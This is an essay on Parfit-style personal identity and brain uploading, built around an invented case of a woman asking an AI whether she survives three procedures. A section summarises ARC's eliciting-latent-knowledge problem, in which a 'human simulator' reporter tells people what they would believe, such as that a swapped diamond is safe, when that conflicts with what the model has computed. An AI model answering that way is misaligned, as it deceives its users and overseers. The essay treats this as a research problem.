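# Empty questions about personal identity, and whether an AI should report what continues instead of who survives

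## The question "is the upload me?" and the facts it depends on

Personal identity over time is the relation that makes someone at one moment the same person as someone at another. Philosophers since John Locke, in the seventeenth century, have disagreed about whether that relation consists in having the same body, continuity of memory and character, or having the same soul. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) instead asked whether the question "will that be me?" always has an answer, and whether the answer matters as much as people suppose. His paper *Personal Identity* (1971) opens with the claim that we can describe cases in which we know the answer to every other question but have no idea how to answer the one about identity.

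An upload, a computer emulation that engineers make from a scan of a person's brain, may be a case of this kind. Anyone considering the scan would want to know whether she would wake up afterwards, and she might ask an AI system that understands the procedure better than any person does. The people who train that system would have to decide what would count as a truthful answer.

In an invented case, Ada can choose among three procedures, and she asks an AI whether she will be the person who exists after each one.

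- In procedure (a), surgeons replace her neurons with electronic devices, a few at a time, over a year. Each device takes in the signals that its neuron took in and passes on the signals that its neuron would have passed on. Her memories and character change about as much as they would in any other year, and at the end of it she has no neurons left.
- In procedure (b), a machine scans her brain and destroys it in doing so. A computer then runs one emulation, which keeps 95% of the psychological connections that would normally hold between Ada on one day and Ada on the next.
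- In procedure (c), the machine makes the same scan, and two computers each run an emulation from it. Each emulation keeps the same 95%.

The description deliberately leaves open whether the emulations are conscious and which connections make up the missing 5%.

Procedures (b) and (c) are adapted from a well-known thought experiment. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines a Teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body, and a machine on Mars then builds an exact copy, his Replica, out of new matter. Some readers think this is a fast way to travel, and others think it is a way of dying. In a second version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but fatally damages his heart, and he spends some of his last days talking to his Replica over an intercom. Both versions differ from Ada's procedures in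 that Parfit's Replica is made of flesh, and this difference will matter a good deal.

### Two kinds of sameness

Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, without being numerically identical, or one and the same ball. Conversely, as Parfit points out in *The Unimportance of Identity*, a ball that has been painted red is no longer just like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. People confuse the two kinds of identity when they say that a friend is no longer the same person since her accident. They mean that she is still the same woman but her character has changed.

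Ada's question is about numerical identity, that is, whether anyone living after the procedure will be her. She may expect the procedure to change her, but a person can change and still be the same person, as people expect when they marry.

Procedure (c) shows that likeness alone cannot answer Ada's question. When the two computers start, the emulations are psychologically exactly alike, but there are still two of them, since an operator could switch one off and leave the other running. So even a perfect scan, at 100% instead of 95%, would not make an emulation the same person as Ada simply by making it like her.

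### Physical and psychological continuity

If likeness is not enough, identity must depend on some connection between the earlier person and the later one. One candidate is physical continuity, the continued existence of enough of the same brain or body. The idea comes from ordinary objects. The ball on the table tonight is the ball somebody used last year if a continuous path through space and time links the two, with a ball at every point on the path, and each stage of the ball helps to cause the next. For people, only the brain has to continue, since a patient can survive losing a leg or having a heart transplant. The version Parfit thinks best requires only that enough of the brain continue to exist to be the brain of a living person.

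There is no such continuity in (b) and (c). Procedure (a) is less clear. Parfit gives the example of a wooden ship that carpenters repair bit by bit while it floats in harbour. After fifty years none of the original timber is left, and it is still the same ship. By that standard Ada's brain keeps its physical continuity all through the year. But the carpenters replaced wood with wood, while Ada's surgeons are replacing cells with electronics. If a brain is a kind of living tissue, hers is gone by December, but if it is whatever organ does a certain job, she still has one. Both readings fit the definition of physical continuity, so anybody who reports on (a) will have to say which one they are using.

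The other candidate is psychological. Locke proposed that a later person is the same as an earlier one if the later person remembers the earlier one's experiences. This cannot be right as it stands, because a man who has forgotten putting on his shirt this morning is still the man who put it on. Parfit repaired the proposal by adding other kinds of connection and letting the connections form chains. A direct psychological connection holds when someone remembers an earlier experience, acts on an earlier intention, or keeps a belief, desire or character trait. Psychological connectedness consists of these direct connections, and there may be thousands of them or only one between two days of a life. Connectedness is strong when, from one day to the next, a person keeps at least half as many direct connections as almost anyone keeps in ordinary life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping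 chains of strong connectedness.

Continuity has no degrees, but connectedness does. Parfit (1973) compares continuity to being someone's relative and connectedness to being a close relative. All of a person's relatives are equally her relatives, but some are closer than others.

Suppose that 70% of Ada's psychological connections survive each decade. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody has counted a person's connections, and it is far from obvious that the memory of a wedding and a dislike of olives should count equally. Over two decades, 49% of the connections survive (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). That is just under half, so Ada at fifty is not strongly connected to Ada at thirty. But losing 30% in ten years means losing only about one connection in ten thousand each day, so Ada is strongly connected from each day to the next. These daily connections form an unbroken chain from thirty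 to fifty, so Ada at fifty is psychologically continuous with Ada at thirty.

This is also why Parfit could not use strong connectedness as the test of identity. Identity is transitive, so if Ada at fifty is the same person as Ada at forty, and Ada at forty is the same person as Ada at thirty, then Ada at fifty is the same person as Ada at thirty. On the figures above, strong connectedness holds across each decade but not across the full twenty years, so it is not transitive. Continuity, like identity, is transitive.

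The emulation in procedure (b) keeps 95% of Ada's connections, far above the threshold of one half. At the rate just supposed, she would lose 5% anyway in about seventeen months of ordinary life. But if engineers made fourteen such copies in a row, each from the one before, the last would keep 0.95 to the fourteenth power, again about 49%. It would be continuous with Ada but not strongly connected to her. A scan may also do more harm than forgetting the same amount, because people tend to hold on to what they use and care about, while a scanner's errors could fall anywhere, including on everything Ada knows about her sister.

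Percentages leave out the cause of the connections, and on most accounts the cause matters. Parfit describes a climber who loses consciousness in a fall. His companion shouted something just before the fall and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. His impression is accurate, but it is not a memory of the experience because it comes from the companion's story. Parfit therefore defines Relation R as psychological connectedness and continuity *with the right kind of cause*. On a strict reading, only the normal cause counts, which involves the continued existence of the brain, so the emulations in (b) and (c) remember nothing. A broader reading accepts any reliable cause, including a working scanner. Parfit holds that any cause will do when deciding what matters.

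An old objection, from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, is that a person can remember only her own experiences, so memory presupposes identity and cannot be part of what identity consists in. If Butler were right, an AI could not count how many of Ada's memories an emulation had without first deciding whether the emulation was Ada. Parfit answers with a wider notion, quasi-memory. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember having it, if *somebody* did have it, and if her seeming to remember depends causally on it in the right kind of way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and Jane, who has never been to Italy, seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice. She can conclude that she is quasi-remembering what Paul saw. An AI could list Ada's connections to the emulation in the same terms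 without deciding whether the emulation is Ada.

With these definitions, the facts of the three procedures are as follows.

| Procedure | Physical continuity | Direct connections | Cause of the connections | People afterwards who stand in the relation to Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Depends on whether devices can make up a brain | As in an ordinary year | Devices that take over from neurons in place | One |
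| (b) | None | 95% of the normal day-to-day number | Scan and emulation | One |
| (c) | None | 95% in each emulation | Scan and emulation | Two |

Only the last column differs between (b) and (c). The course notes *What Matters in Survival* state the usual psychological view of identity as a formula, identity = Relation R + uniqueness, and (c) is (b) without the uniqueness. Parfit's argument from fission, the division of one person into two, addresses how much the loss of uniqueness should trouble Ada.

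### Reductionism and the further fact

According to reductionism, an AI that could fill in every cell of that table correctly would know everything there is to know about Ada's identity, because a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological continuities. Reductionists can still accept that people exist. Parfit compares a person to a nation, whose existence just consists in a group of people living together in certain ways on some territory, though the nation is not the same thing as the group or the land. He also imagines someone who knows that several trees stand together on a hill and then learns that such a group can be called a copse. That person has learned something about English but, except trivially, nothing about the trees. Likewise, on the reductionist view, someone who knows all the continuities between Ada and a later person, and who understands the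 concept of a person, can work out whatever there is to work out about whether they are the same person.

Those who believe in a further fact deny this. They hold that identity is something over and above all the continuities, so two outcomes could match in every row and column of the table and still differ in whether Ada was there. In the best-known version, each person is a soul or Cartesian Ego, a purely mental thing that exists entirely or not at all. Parfit distinguishes a second version, in which people are not separate things of that sort but identity is still a further fact. If either version is true, an AI that knew every detail of the scan could still not know the answer to Ada's question, and its honest reply might be that it cannot tell. Parfit thinks the belief in Egos might have been true, but he rejects it because there is no good evidence for it and some evidence against it.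 The dispute is therefore partly about evidence, which gives an AI's designers a reason to be wary of writing one side of it into the training data as settled.

### What Ada would have to know first

In Parfit's sense, a question is empty when its possible answers are different descriptions of the same outcome. Whether Ada's question can be empty needs an argument, but on Parfit's account it is not empty at first. Parfit observes that people who ask whether they are about to die are seldom asking about a concept. They do not know what will happen to their bodies, or whether their brains will go on supporting consciousness. Their question becomes one about words only once they know such things, and Ada knows hardly any of them at the outset.

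She first needs to know what the procedure physically does, including whether the scanner destroys her brain. If it leaves her alive for a week, she is in the position of the traveller with the damaged heart. She also needs to know how many copies there will be, whether anyone will keep the emulation running, and for how long. These are all factual questions, and an AI that answered them by remarking that the self is indeterminate would be evading them.

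The 95% figure also needs scrutiny, because an emulation can seem to have kept a connection that it has lost. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their inner causes, from an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model captures the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. This distinction matters for Relation R because a fabricated childhood memory, however well it fits, does not depend on anything the child went through, and so is not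 a quasi-memory. Ada therefore needs to know how the emulation produces its apparent memories. She cannot find this out by talking to it, since a good enough simulation would converse in the same way.

Some relevant facts lie outside the procedure. If biologists watch an unfamiliar animal go through a strange change, whether the resulting creature is the same animal may depend, as Parfit notes, on whether the change is part of its kind's natural development or a form of reproduction. The biologists may have to study other members of the species to find out. Parfit sets this complication aside for cases of artificial intervention, which include Ada's. Rules can matter too. When a club stops meeting and some former members start one with the same name years later, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, unless the old club had a rule about how members could reconvene it. Similarly,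 a legislature could pass a law that an upload inherits a person's property and debts. The AI could then look up the answer to "is the upload legally me?", but that would not show that Ada's own question had an answer.

The most important question on the list is whether the emulation is conscious, which is separate from the question of identity. If nothing in (b) has any experiences after the scan, there is nobody for Ada to be, and she can take no comfort from any theory about continuities. Parfit insists that this question is not empty. He imagines a creature very unlike human beings that wriggles vigorously after what seems to be an injury. Observers who know everything about its behaviour and neurophysiology ask whether it is in great pain or is merely an insentient machine. A behaviourist might say that these two descriptions fit one state of affairs. Parfit finds that incredible and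 thinks they are two quite different possibilities. He is stating a conviction more than arguing for it, and because his example contrasts great pain with no experience at all, it leaves room for doubtful cases at the edge of consciousness. Still, someone who accepts everything he says about identity can hold that "will the emulation feel anything?" has a true answer that nobody knows.

The point matters more for uploads than for most of the cases in the older literature. When Parfit assumes that his Replica wakes up, thinks and feels, few readers object, because the Replica has a living brain exactly like his. An emulation runs on a computer, and it is an open question whether that is enough for consciousness. This uncertainty extends to whether the emulation has quasi-memories. To have a quasi-memory a person must *seem* to remember, and it is disputable whether anything seems any way to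 a system without experience. If the emulation in (b) is not conscious, the 95% may be a count of states that function like memories and intentions but are not real ones. Procedure (a) carries the same risk spread over a year, with no obvious week in which to look for a change.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that no recording method has yet captured the individual spikes of individual neurons across a whole brain in any organism, where "whole" means more than 90% of the neurons at once. Maps of wiring are further along. Researchers have completed several connectomes, or full wiring diagrams, of the adult fruit fly, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces a map of the complete male fly brain. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company took a brain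 model of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, based on one that other researchers had published in 2024, and connected it to a simulated body. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the 2024 model takes from the fly which neurons connect to which, and by how many contacts. Its builders used a further model to predict the type of each synapse, and they gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these for each cell. Discussing the demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly's connectome, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. For human brains, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a researcher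 who spent a year on the subject, predicts an emulation probably within the next few decades and not within the next few years. The essay also says that the relationship between the firing of neurons, personality and consciousness is not yet understood, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their report.

### Getting an answer out of a model that has one

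Ada's AI may have worked out much of what she needs to know and still give her a false answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with a toy example, the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with more sensors and actuators than a person could operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the system takes those actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people judge to be good.

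Some of those sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks perfect. But the predictor predicted that footage correctly because of the swap or tampering, so its computation must represent what happened somewhere. In this loose sense, the predictor "knows" about it.

To get at such knowledge, developers can add a reporter, a second part of the model that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in words, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the right answer, and hope that it will still answer truthfully in situations people cannot follow. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator translates what the predictor has computed into human concepts. A human simulator predicts what a person who saw only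 the footage and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two agree when people can see what is going on, but if the camera shows a fake diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training examples sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better than the direct translator, because it copies their errors.

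In Ada's version, her AI shows her predicted footage of the emulation in (b) chatting with her sister about a holiday they took as girls, and Ada asks whether the emulation will really remember the holiday. A human simulator answers yes, because a person watching the footage would conclude that. A direct translator checks whether the story comes from the memory trace in Ada's brain or whether the system filled a gap with something plausible.

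A direct translator can exist only if the predictor's concepts correspond in some way to human ones. Christiano and colleagues make this precise by supposing that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probable values of some depend on the values of others. In an easy case, the person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translation is then a simple function that searches the points for the diamond and returns the human value that matches its location.

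In worse cases, a predictor might represent the world as atoms, as higher-level regularities for which people have no words, or as a tangle that no person would recognise as concepts. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, and the tangled kind worries them most. The mismatch also undermines the obvious remedy of rewarding the simpler reporter. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whose size is fixed. A direct translator has to bridge the gap between the predictor's representation and human concepts, so it becomes more complicated as the gap widens, until the human simulator is the simpler of the two. The three researchers consider a series of such remedies, some of which change the data while others penalise complexity or computing time. They find a counterexample to each, but think a few are worth pursuing.

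Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to a "narrow" version of the problem, narrow elicitation for short, which covers only questions that already have a meaning for people and have an unambiguous answer. An answer counts as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. The missing diamond meets all three conditions, and they remark that facts of this kind are not philosophically fraught.

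Some of Ada's questions may not fall within that limit. A direct translator could in principle answer whether the scanner destroys her brain, how many emulations will run, and whether a given anecdote comes from a given memory trace, since these are like the question about the diamond. But even an honest translator might have no latent knowledge to report about whether an emulation is conscious. A predictor's accuracy is judged on observable things, so a model could predict every word and movement of an emulation without having a variable for whether the emulation feels anything. Identity raises a further doubt. Ada's picture of the world has a variable for whether a future person is her, and its two values are yes and no. A direct translator is supposed to set it to the value that the facts support, but ARC's set-up doesn't guarantee that the facts, even all of them, support one value over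 the other.

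## Deciding whether the question has an answer

An AI may give neither a yes nor a no because it doesn't know the fact, because the question has two meanings, because the case is borderline, or because the question is empty. People who discuss uploading tend to call all of these "unclear", but more evidence helps only when the AI doesn't know the fact, and asking the questioner what she meant helps only when the question has two meanings.

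If Ada asked whether anyone will still be running the emulation in (b) five years after the scan, the problem would be ignorance. There will be a fact about that, but nobody knows it yet. If she asked whether the emulation will remember her wedding, the problem would be ambiguity. It will not remember the wedding in the strict sense of "remember", but it will in the broader sense if the scanner captured the memory trace. The question has an answer in each sense, so Ada only has to say which one she means.

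Suppose instead that somebody asks in June, when the surgeons in (a) have replaced half of Ada's neurons, whether her brain is still biological. Examining the brain again would not help, and there may be nothing more to say about what the questioner meant. The term "biological brain" is too vague to settle the case. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares such borderline cases to heaps of sand. People may have no idea whether sixteen grains make a heap, but they do not think they are missing a fact about the sand.

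Suppose Ada has learned everything else about (b), including that the emulation is conscious, and asks again whether it will be her. If reductionism is true, her question is empty, because "yes" and "no" would both describe the same outcome, which she already knows about.

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit separates the claim that a question is empty from the claim that it has no answer. The woman who wakes up in Ada's bed tomorrow will be Ada, so the question of whether she will be Ada has an answer. But on his view, the question is still empty for anyone who already knows all the continuities. For an upload, we therefore have to settle whether a yes and a no would describe different outcomes, which depends on whether reductionism is true. We also have to settle whether our concept of a person favours either description.

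### The fear of tomorrow's pain

Most people find it hard to believe that "will that be me?" could lack an answer, and Bernard Williams (1970) gave the best-known reason in *The Self and the Future*. Pomona College's course notes, *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), set out his argument in steps. Someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that you will lose some of your memories first, which is no comfort. Then he says that you will be given a fictional person's character and memories, and finally a real person's. If your fear is reasonable at the start, it seems reasonable at every later step, so it seems that you will be the one in pain whatever happens to your mind beforehand.

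Parfit retells the case with a surgeon who uses three switches to alter the mind of a conscious patient in great pain. The first erases the patient's memories, the second makes him believe he is Napoleon, and the third gives him Napoleon's character. The patient has no reason to expect any of these switches to stop the pain, and he might be suffering too much to notice the changes. A critic could say that some psychological continuity remains, since each moment of pain leaves a short memory in the next. Parfit answers by adding a moment of unconsciousness, which breaks the chain. The case still seems to show that a person survives as long as his brain continues to exist and support consciousness.

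Procedure (b) leaves no brain, so the fear that Williams describes gives Ada no direct guidance about it. There is also reason to be careful with the fear itself. *Williams on the self and the future* (Ninan 2021) explains Williams's claim that the same case, in which two people seem to exchange bodies, favours bodily continuity when imagined from the inside and psychological continuity when imagined from the outside. Anyone who watches predicted footage of an emulation talking about Ada's childhood is imagining her case from the outside, so the footage could make the emulation seem more like Ada than it would to her on the morning of the scan.

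The fear also seems to require a yes-or-no answer, and the notes from Pomona College contain an argument that there must be one. Suppose it could be indeterminate whether I am the same person as Q, who will see a white room. Then it would be indeterminate whether I see the white room. But that cannot be indeterminate, so it cannot be indeterminate whether I am Q.

A reductionist can resist the claim about seeing. Somebody definitely sees the room, and that person can truly say "I see it". But there may be no answer to whether that person is the one who was there before the operation. The argument had to prove that this question must have an answer, and that claim gets its plausibility from the separate thought that the experience must either occur or not. The reductionist's reply contains no logical error, but, as Parfit concedes, it doesn't make the conclusion any easier to believe from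 the first-person point of view.

### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit answers Williams by turning the case into a series, which he calls the Psychological Spectrum. The surgeon has many switches, and each replaces a few of the patient's memories or one of his traits with Napoleon's. It is hard to believe that one more switch could determine whether the patient lives or dies, so he seems to survive in every case, including the last, where none of his psychology remains.

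The Physical Spectrum applies the same reasoning to the body. In a single operation, scientists replace anywhere from 1% to 100% of a person's cells with exact duplicates. The person who wakes up is always psychologically just like the patient, and there seems to be no percentage at which the patient dies. So the patient seems to survive in every case here too, although replacing all the cells amounts to teletransportation. Someone could accept both results by holding that either physical or psychological continuity is enough for survival.

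The Combined Spectrum rules out that reply by reducing physical and psychological continuity together. At the near end, the scientists do nothing. In the next case, they replace a few cells with cells that are not exact duplicates, and the patient wakes up with a few apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting. Further along, they replace more cells, and the patient's character becomes more like Garbo's. At the far end, they destroy the patient's brain and body and use new matter to build a Replica of Garbo as she was at thirty.

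1. At the near end, the person who wakes up is the patient.
2. At the far end, the person who wakes up is not the patient.
3. Any two neighbouring cases differ only by a few cells and one small psychological change.
4. If every case has a yes or no answer, there must be two neighbouring cases such that the patient survives in one and ceases to exist in the next.
5. Unless identity is a further fact, it is incredible that so small a difference could separate the two.
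6. So, if there is no further fact, some cases in the middle have no answer.

The description of the spectrum assumes that a person's psychology depends on the state of his brain. If a soul carried the patient's memories, replacing his cells might leave him unchanged up to some critical point and then wipe out his whole psychology at once. Parfit thinks we have good evidence that this would not happen. Performing the operations would not reveal the line either. At some point in the series, a person would deny being the patient for the first time, but we would have no reason to trust his denial or the earlier people's claims to be the patient.

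The question is also empty in the middle cases, because a person could know exactly which cells and memories will be lost without knowing whether to call the result "me". But this does not show that Ada's question about (b) has no answer. The middle cases preserve some of each kind of continuity, while the emulation in (b) has 95% of the psychological connections and no physical continuity. It would be a middle case only if, say, the engineers blended her scan with a stranger's.

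For a case like (b), Parfit also needs to claim that our concept of a person does not settle whether psychological continuity is enough when it lacks its normal cause. His Replica on Mars is someone else if identity requires the same brain, but is him if any reliable cause will do. He thinks these two answers describe the same journey. He acknowledges that some people will think it plainly wrong to call the Replica him, and replies that they should then look for empty questions in the middle of the Physical Spectrum. Ada could therefore accept the whole argument from the Combined Spectrum and still hold that (b) has a definite answer.

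### One sharp line or two

Anthony Brueckner (1993), in *Parfit on what matters in survival*, objected that the argument against a sharp line also counts against a range of cases with no answer. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, sets out the objection and replies to it. Suppose that, in a spectrum of 1,000 cases, the person who wakes up is definitely the patient in the first 300, there is no answer in the next 400, and he is definitely someone else in the last 300. There are now two sharp lines, after case 300 and after case 700. The cases on either side of each line are as alike as any other neighbours, so if one such line is incredible, two should be no easier to accept.

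The natural response is that the range of cases where the question has no answer lacks sharp boundaries. Around case 300 it would be unclear whether the question had an answer, so there would be borderline cases of being borderline. But these cases also have boundaries, and the same objection applies there. Parfit admits that he does not know how to solve this problem, though he is sure that it cannot show that there are no borderline cases.

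The comparison with heaps gives Parfit some support, since the same reasoning would produce two sharp lines between heaps and non-heaps, and few people conclude that some exact number of grains must make a heap. But the objection does weaken the fifth step of the argument. Parfit relied on a sharp line being hard to believe, and every account of the middle cases, including his own, seems to have trouble avoiding sharp lines somewhere. The objection also means that an AI might be unable to say even whether a question about identity has an answer.

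### A best description that is not the truth

In the middle of the Combined Spectrum, any answer would be arbitrary, and Parfit thinks giving one would be pointless and perhaps misleading. But some empty questions have a best description. His political example of an empty question is about the French Socialist Party, which split in 1881. Given certain further details, the question of whether the party ceased to exist or continued as one of the two new parties would be empty, and a historian could know exactly what happened without answering it.

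Ada's procedure (c) has a similar structure. She might be one emulation, the other, both or neither. The two emulations start out exactly alike, so choosing one would be arbitrary. If they are two different people, she cannot be identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other. Treating them as one person with a divided mind has strange consequences, as Parfit shows. Two people who result from a division might forget each other, meet years later and play tennis, and we would have to say that one person was playing against himself. Describing Ada as neither emulation avoids these difficulties, so it is the best description.

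Brueckner found this puzzling, because if none of the answers is true, none can fit the facts better than the others. Parfit replies that he never claimed that one did. The best description, he says, is the one we should adopt if we decide to make our concept more precise. He gives several reasons for not calling it true. We have not refined our concept in this way, and people who offer other descriptions do not misunderstand the word "person". Most of us also still half believe that identity is a deep further fact, so we would take "it is true that you will be neither" to mean that something is missing. The description is also best only if identity is not what matters. If identity did matter, the description would wrongly imply that division is as bad as death, so calling it true would beg the question in an argument about what matters.

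*Parfit on Division* objects that Parfit gives no argument against leaving the matter indeterminate, and that logic does not force anyone to choose "neither". The paper also shows how a rule against branching can go wrong when applied to every case. A scanner on Earth makes a copy of Nancy on Mars, while Nancy walks out of the machine with her own brain and body. A purely psychological criterion with a no-branching rule implies that neither woman is Nancy, although nearly everyone would say that the woman on Earth is. If Ada's scanner left her brain intact, "neither" would be a poor description of her case too. It is the best description of (c) only because both candidates are emulations with equal claims.

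### Souls and other further facts

People who believe in a further fact accept that there may be a sharp line, because they think the further fact could hold on one side of it and not on the other. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne defends this kind of view in *Personal Identity* (1984), written with Sydney Shoemaker, who opposes it. Swinburne thinks continuity of brain and memory is evidence of identity but not what identity consists in. He imagines a patient who must choose which of two people will be rewarded and which tortured, after a surgeon puts half of the patient's brain into each of their bodies. Swinburne thinks the patient is taking a real risk, since he may wake up as the person he chose to have tortured, even if nobody could ever find out. On this view, Ada would be taking a similar risk in (c).

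Parfit treats such views as meaningful and describes evidence that would have supported them. A Japanese woman might seem to remember life as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age, including where the warrior buried a bracelet, and archaeologists might then find the bracelet there in undisturbed ground. If most people had memories like this and there were no other explanation, we might have to conclude that something other than the brain carries memory from life to life. We have found no such evidence. Trying procedure (a) on a real patient would be another rough test, since a sudden and total loss of the patient's psychology at some point would surprise anyone who thinks that psychology depends only on the brain.

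A believer can protect the idea of a soul from such tests by denying that the soul is linked to memory and character. But then one soul could replace another at any moment without anyone noticing, and we could not even say that this was unlikely. An AI that took the possibility seriously would have to answer "unknown" when asked whether a person survives ordinary sleep, as well as when asked about uploads. This is a serious drawback of keeping the question open, though it does not prove the view false.

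Parfit also rejects the view that personal identity involves a further fact even though there are no souls. He asks what this fact could consist in if people are not separately existing things, and what could make it hold in one case on the spectrum but not in the next.

### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists about vagueness would say that a question about personal identity can have an answer without the deep fact Parfit looks for. They hold that every vague word, including "heap", has a sharp boundary, and that we cannot know where it lies. Timothy Williamson gives the best-known defence of this view in *Vagueness* (1994). He argues that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but through too many small facts for anyone to work out where it is. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have moved without their noticing, so even a correct guess about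 where it lies would be too lucky to count as knowledge.

If epistemicism is right, the Combined Spectrum has one sharp line, and its position doesn't depend on a soul. Brueckner's two lines are also unnecessary, because there are no cases without answers for them to mark off. The line falls where it does because of how people use the words "same person", and the cases on either side of it still differ only by a few cells and one small psychological change. An epistemicist can therefore say that the question has an unknown answer and still agree with Parfit that Ada would learn nothing further about what will happen to her by knowing it.

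Other philosophers would choose where to draw a line, because they think talk of identity is incoherent without one. Parfit calls this the tidy-minded version of reductionism. He has no strong objection to it, but he points out that an arbitrary line between two nearly identical cases could not justify treating one as survival and the other as death.

Tännsjö makes a more direct challenge in *Morality and Personal Identity*, denying that reductionism leads to indeterminacy. He distinguishes being unable to tell whether someone survives from there being no fact about it, and says that Parfit's cases show only that we can't tell. Scientists found out what water is by reducing it to H2O. Reductionists about persons, he argues, should likewise look for the right criterion and make vague criteria more precise. On this view, even if we knew all the facts about continuity, it would still be a real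 question whether a given criterion captures personal identity.

The dispute depends on whether "person" works like "water". Chemists could discover the nature of water because samples of it shared a structure nobody had yet seen. Ada already knows about every structure and connection in (b), and it is hard to say what else an investigator could discover that would show which criterion was correct. Tännsjö also asks how anyone could reduce an indefinite property to a definite one, but the reduction need not end in anything definite. For example, a heap consists in grains lying together, and it is vague how many grains are enough.

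He is more convincing when he denies that determinate identity requires souls. A person could be a theoretical entity, as he thinks a gene is, meaning something physical whose exact limits the evidence does not settle. *Parfit on Division* adds that people who reject reductionism need not hold that identity is always determinate. So an AI cannot infer from "there are no souls" that Ada's question has no answer, or from "reductionism is false" that it has one. Each inference needs a further premise about how the concept of a person works.

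### Animals and uploads

Animalists, led by philosophers such as the American Eric Olson, find the upload question much easier because they think each of us is a human animal. They usually argue that there is an animal sitting in your chair, and it seems to be thinking. If you are thinking there too, then either you are that animal or there are two thinkers in the chair. The simplest conclusion is that you are the animal. A computer emulation is not an animal and does not continue the life of one, so on this view it is determinately not you, however much it remembers.

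Animalism gives a clear "no" for (b) and (c), but (a) is harder. Ada's heart and lungs keep working all year, and an animal can survive with an artificial part. But her surgeons also replace the parts of the brain that regulate breathing and circulation, and animalists could disagree about whether what is left is still a living organism. Animals also have vague boundaries, so an animalist who says "no" to uploads may still face cases where it is indeterminate whether an animal survives.

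*Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival*, by Olson, also challenges Parfit's reasoning. Olson argues that Parfit's striking claims do not follow from reductionism but depend on an unstated assumption, a generous view of how many material things there are. If Ada's chair contains many overlapping things, one of which ends with her brain while another continues in the computer, we may have to choose which of them "Ada" refers to. If it contains only an animal, we don't face that choice and can just ask what happens to the animal.

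David Chalmers gives two opposing arguments about whether a person survives uploading in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The pessimistic argument starts with a procedure that uploads Dave but leaves him alive. The upload is then plainly not Dave. Destroying Dave's brain would not turn the upload into him, so the upload would not be Dave in a destructive procedure either. On this reasoning, (b) kills Ada. In the optimistic argument, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. Dave seems to survive each replacement, so he survives them all, and on this reasoning Ada survives (a).

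Neither argument is decisive. Someone who thinks identity requires the absence of a rival can reply that destroying the original does make a difference. The optimistic argument reaches a large conclusion by small steps, as the argument about heaps does, but it is helped by the fact that Dave keeps thinking and talking throughout. Chalmers wrote that he would be happy to upload gradually if he had the option, but he was less sure about destructive uploading.

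The contrast between sudden and gradual replacement may be less important than it looks. *Parfit on Division* describes an example of Parfit's in which doctors can cure a brain disease by replacing every cell with a healthy duplicate, either all at once or a piece at a time. The patient ends up with the same new parts either way. Parfit found it unbelievable that the order of removals and insertions could be the difference between life and death. An animalist could accept that it is, since living things survive gradual replacement but not being destroyed and rebuilt.

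The table below covers the case where the emulations are conscious and Ada knows every fact about the continuities. "Unknown" means that there is an answer but she doesn't know it.

| View | (a) Gradual replacement | (b) One emulation | (c) Two emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductionism as Parfit holds it | Yes, if devices can make up a brain; otherwise no answer | No answer | No answer; "neither" is the best description |
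| Psychological continuity from any reliable cause, without branching | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuity of the brain, which the case in Williams seems to favour | Yes, if devices can make up a brain; otherwise no | No | No |
| Souls or another further fact (Swinburne) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; at most one of them |
| Epistemicism | Yes or unknown | Unknown, if the case is borderline | Unknown, if the case is borderline |
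| Determinate identity without souls, as Tännsjö proposes | Unknown until we have the right criterion | Unknown until we have the right criterion | Unknown until we have the right criterion |
| Animalism (Olson) | Yes, if she is still a living organism | No | No |
| Chalmers | Probably yes | Unsettled | Unsettled |

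## Deciding whether identity itself matters

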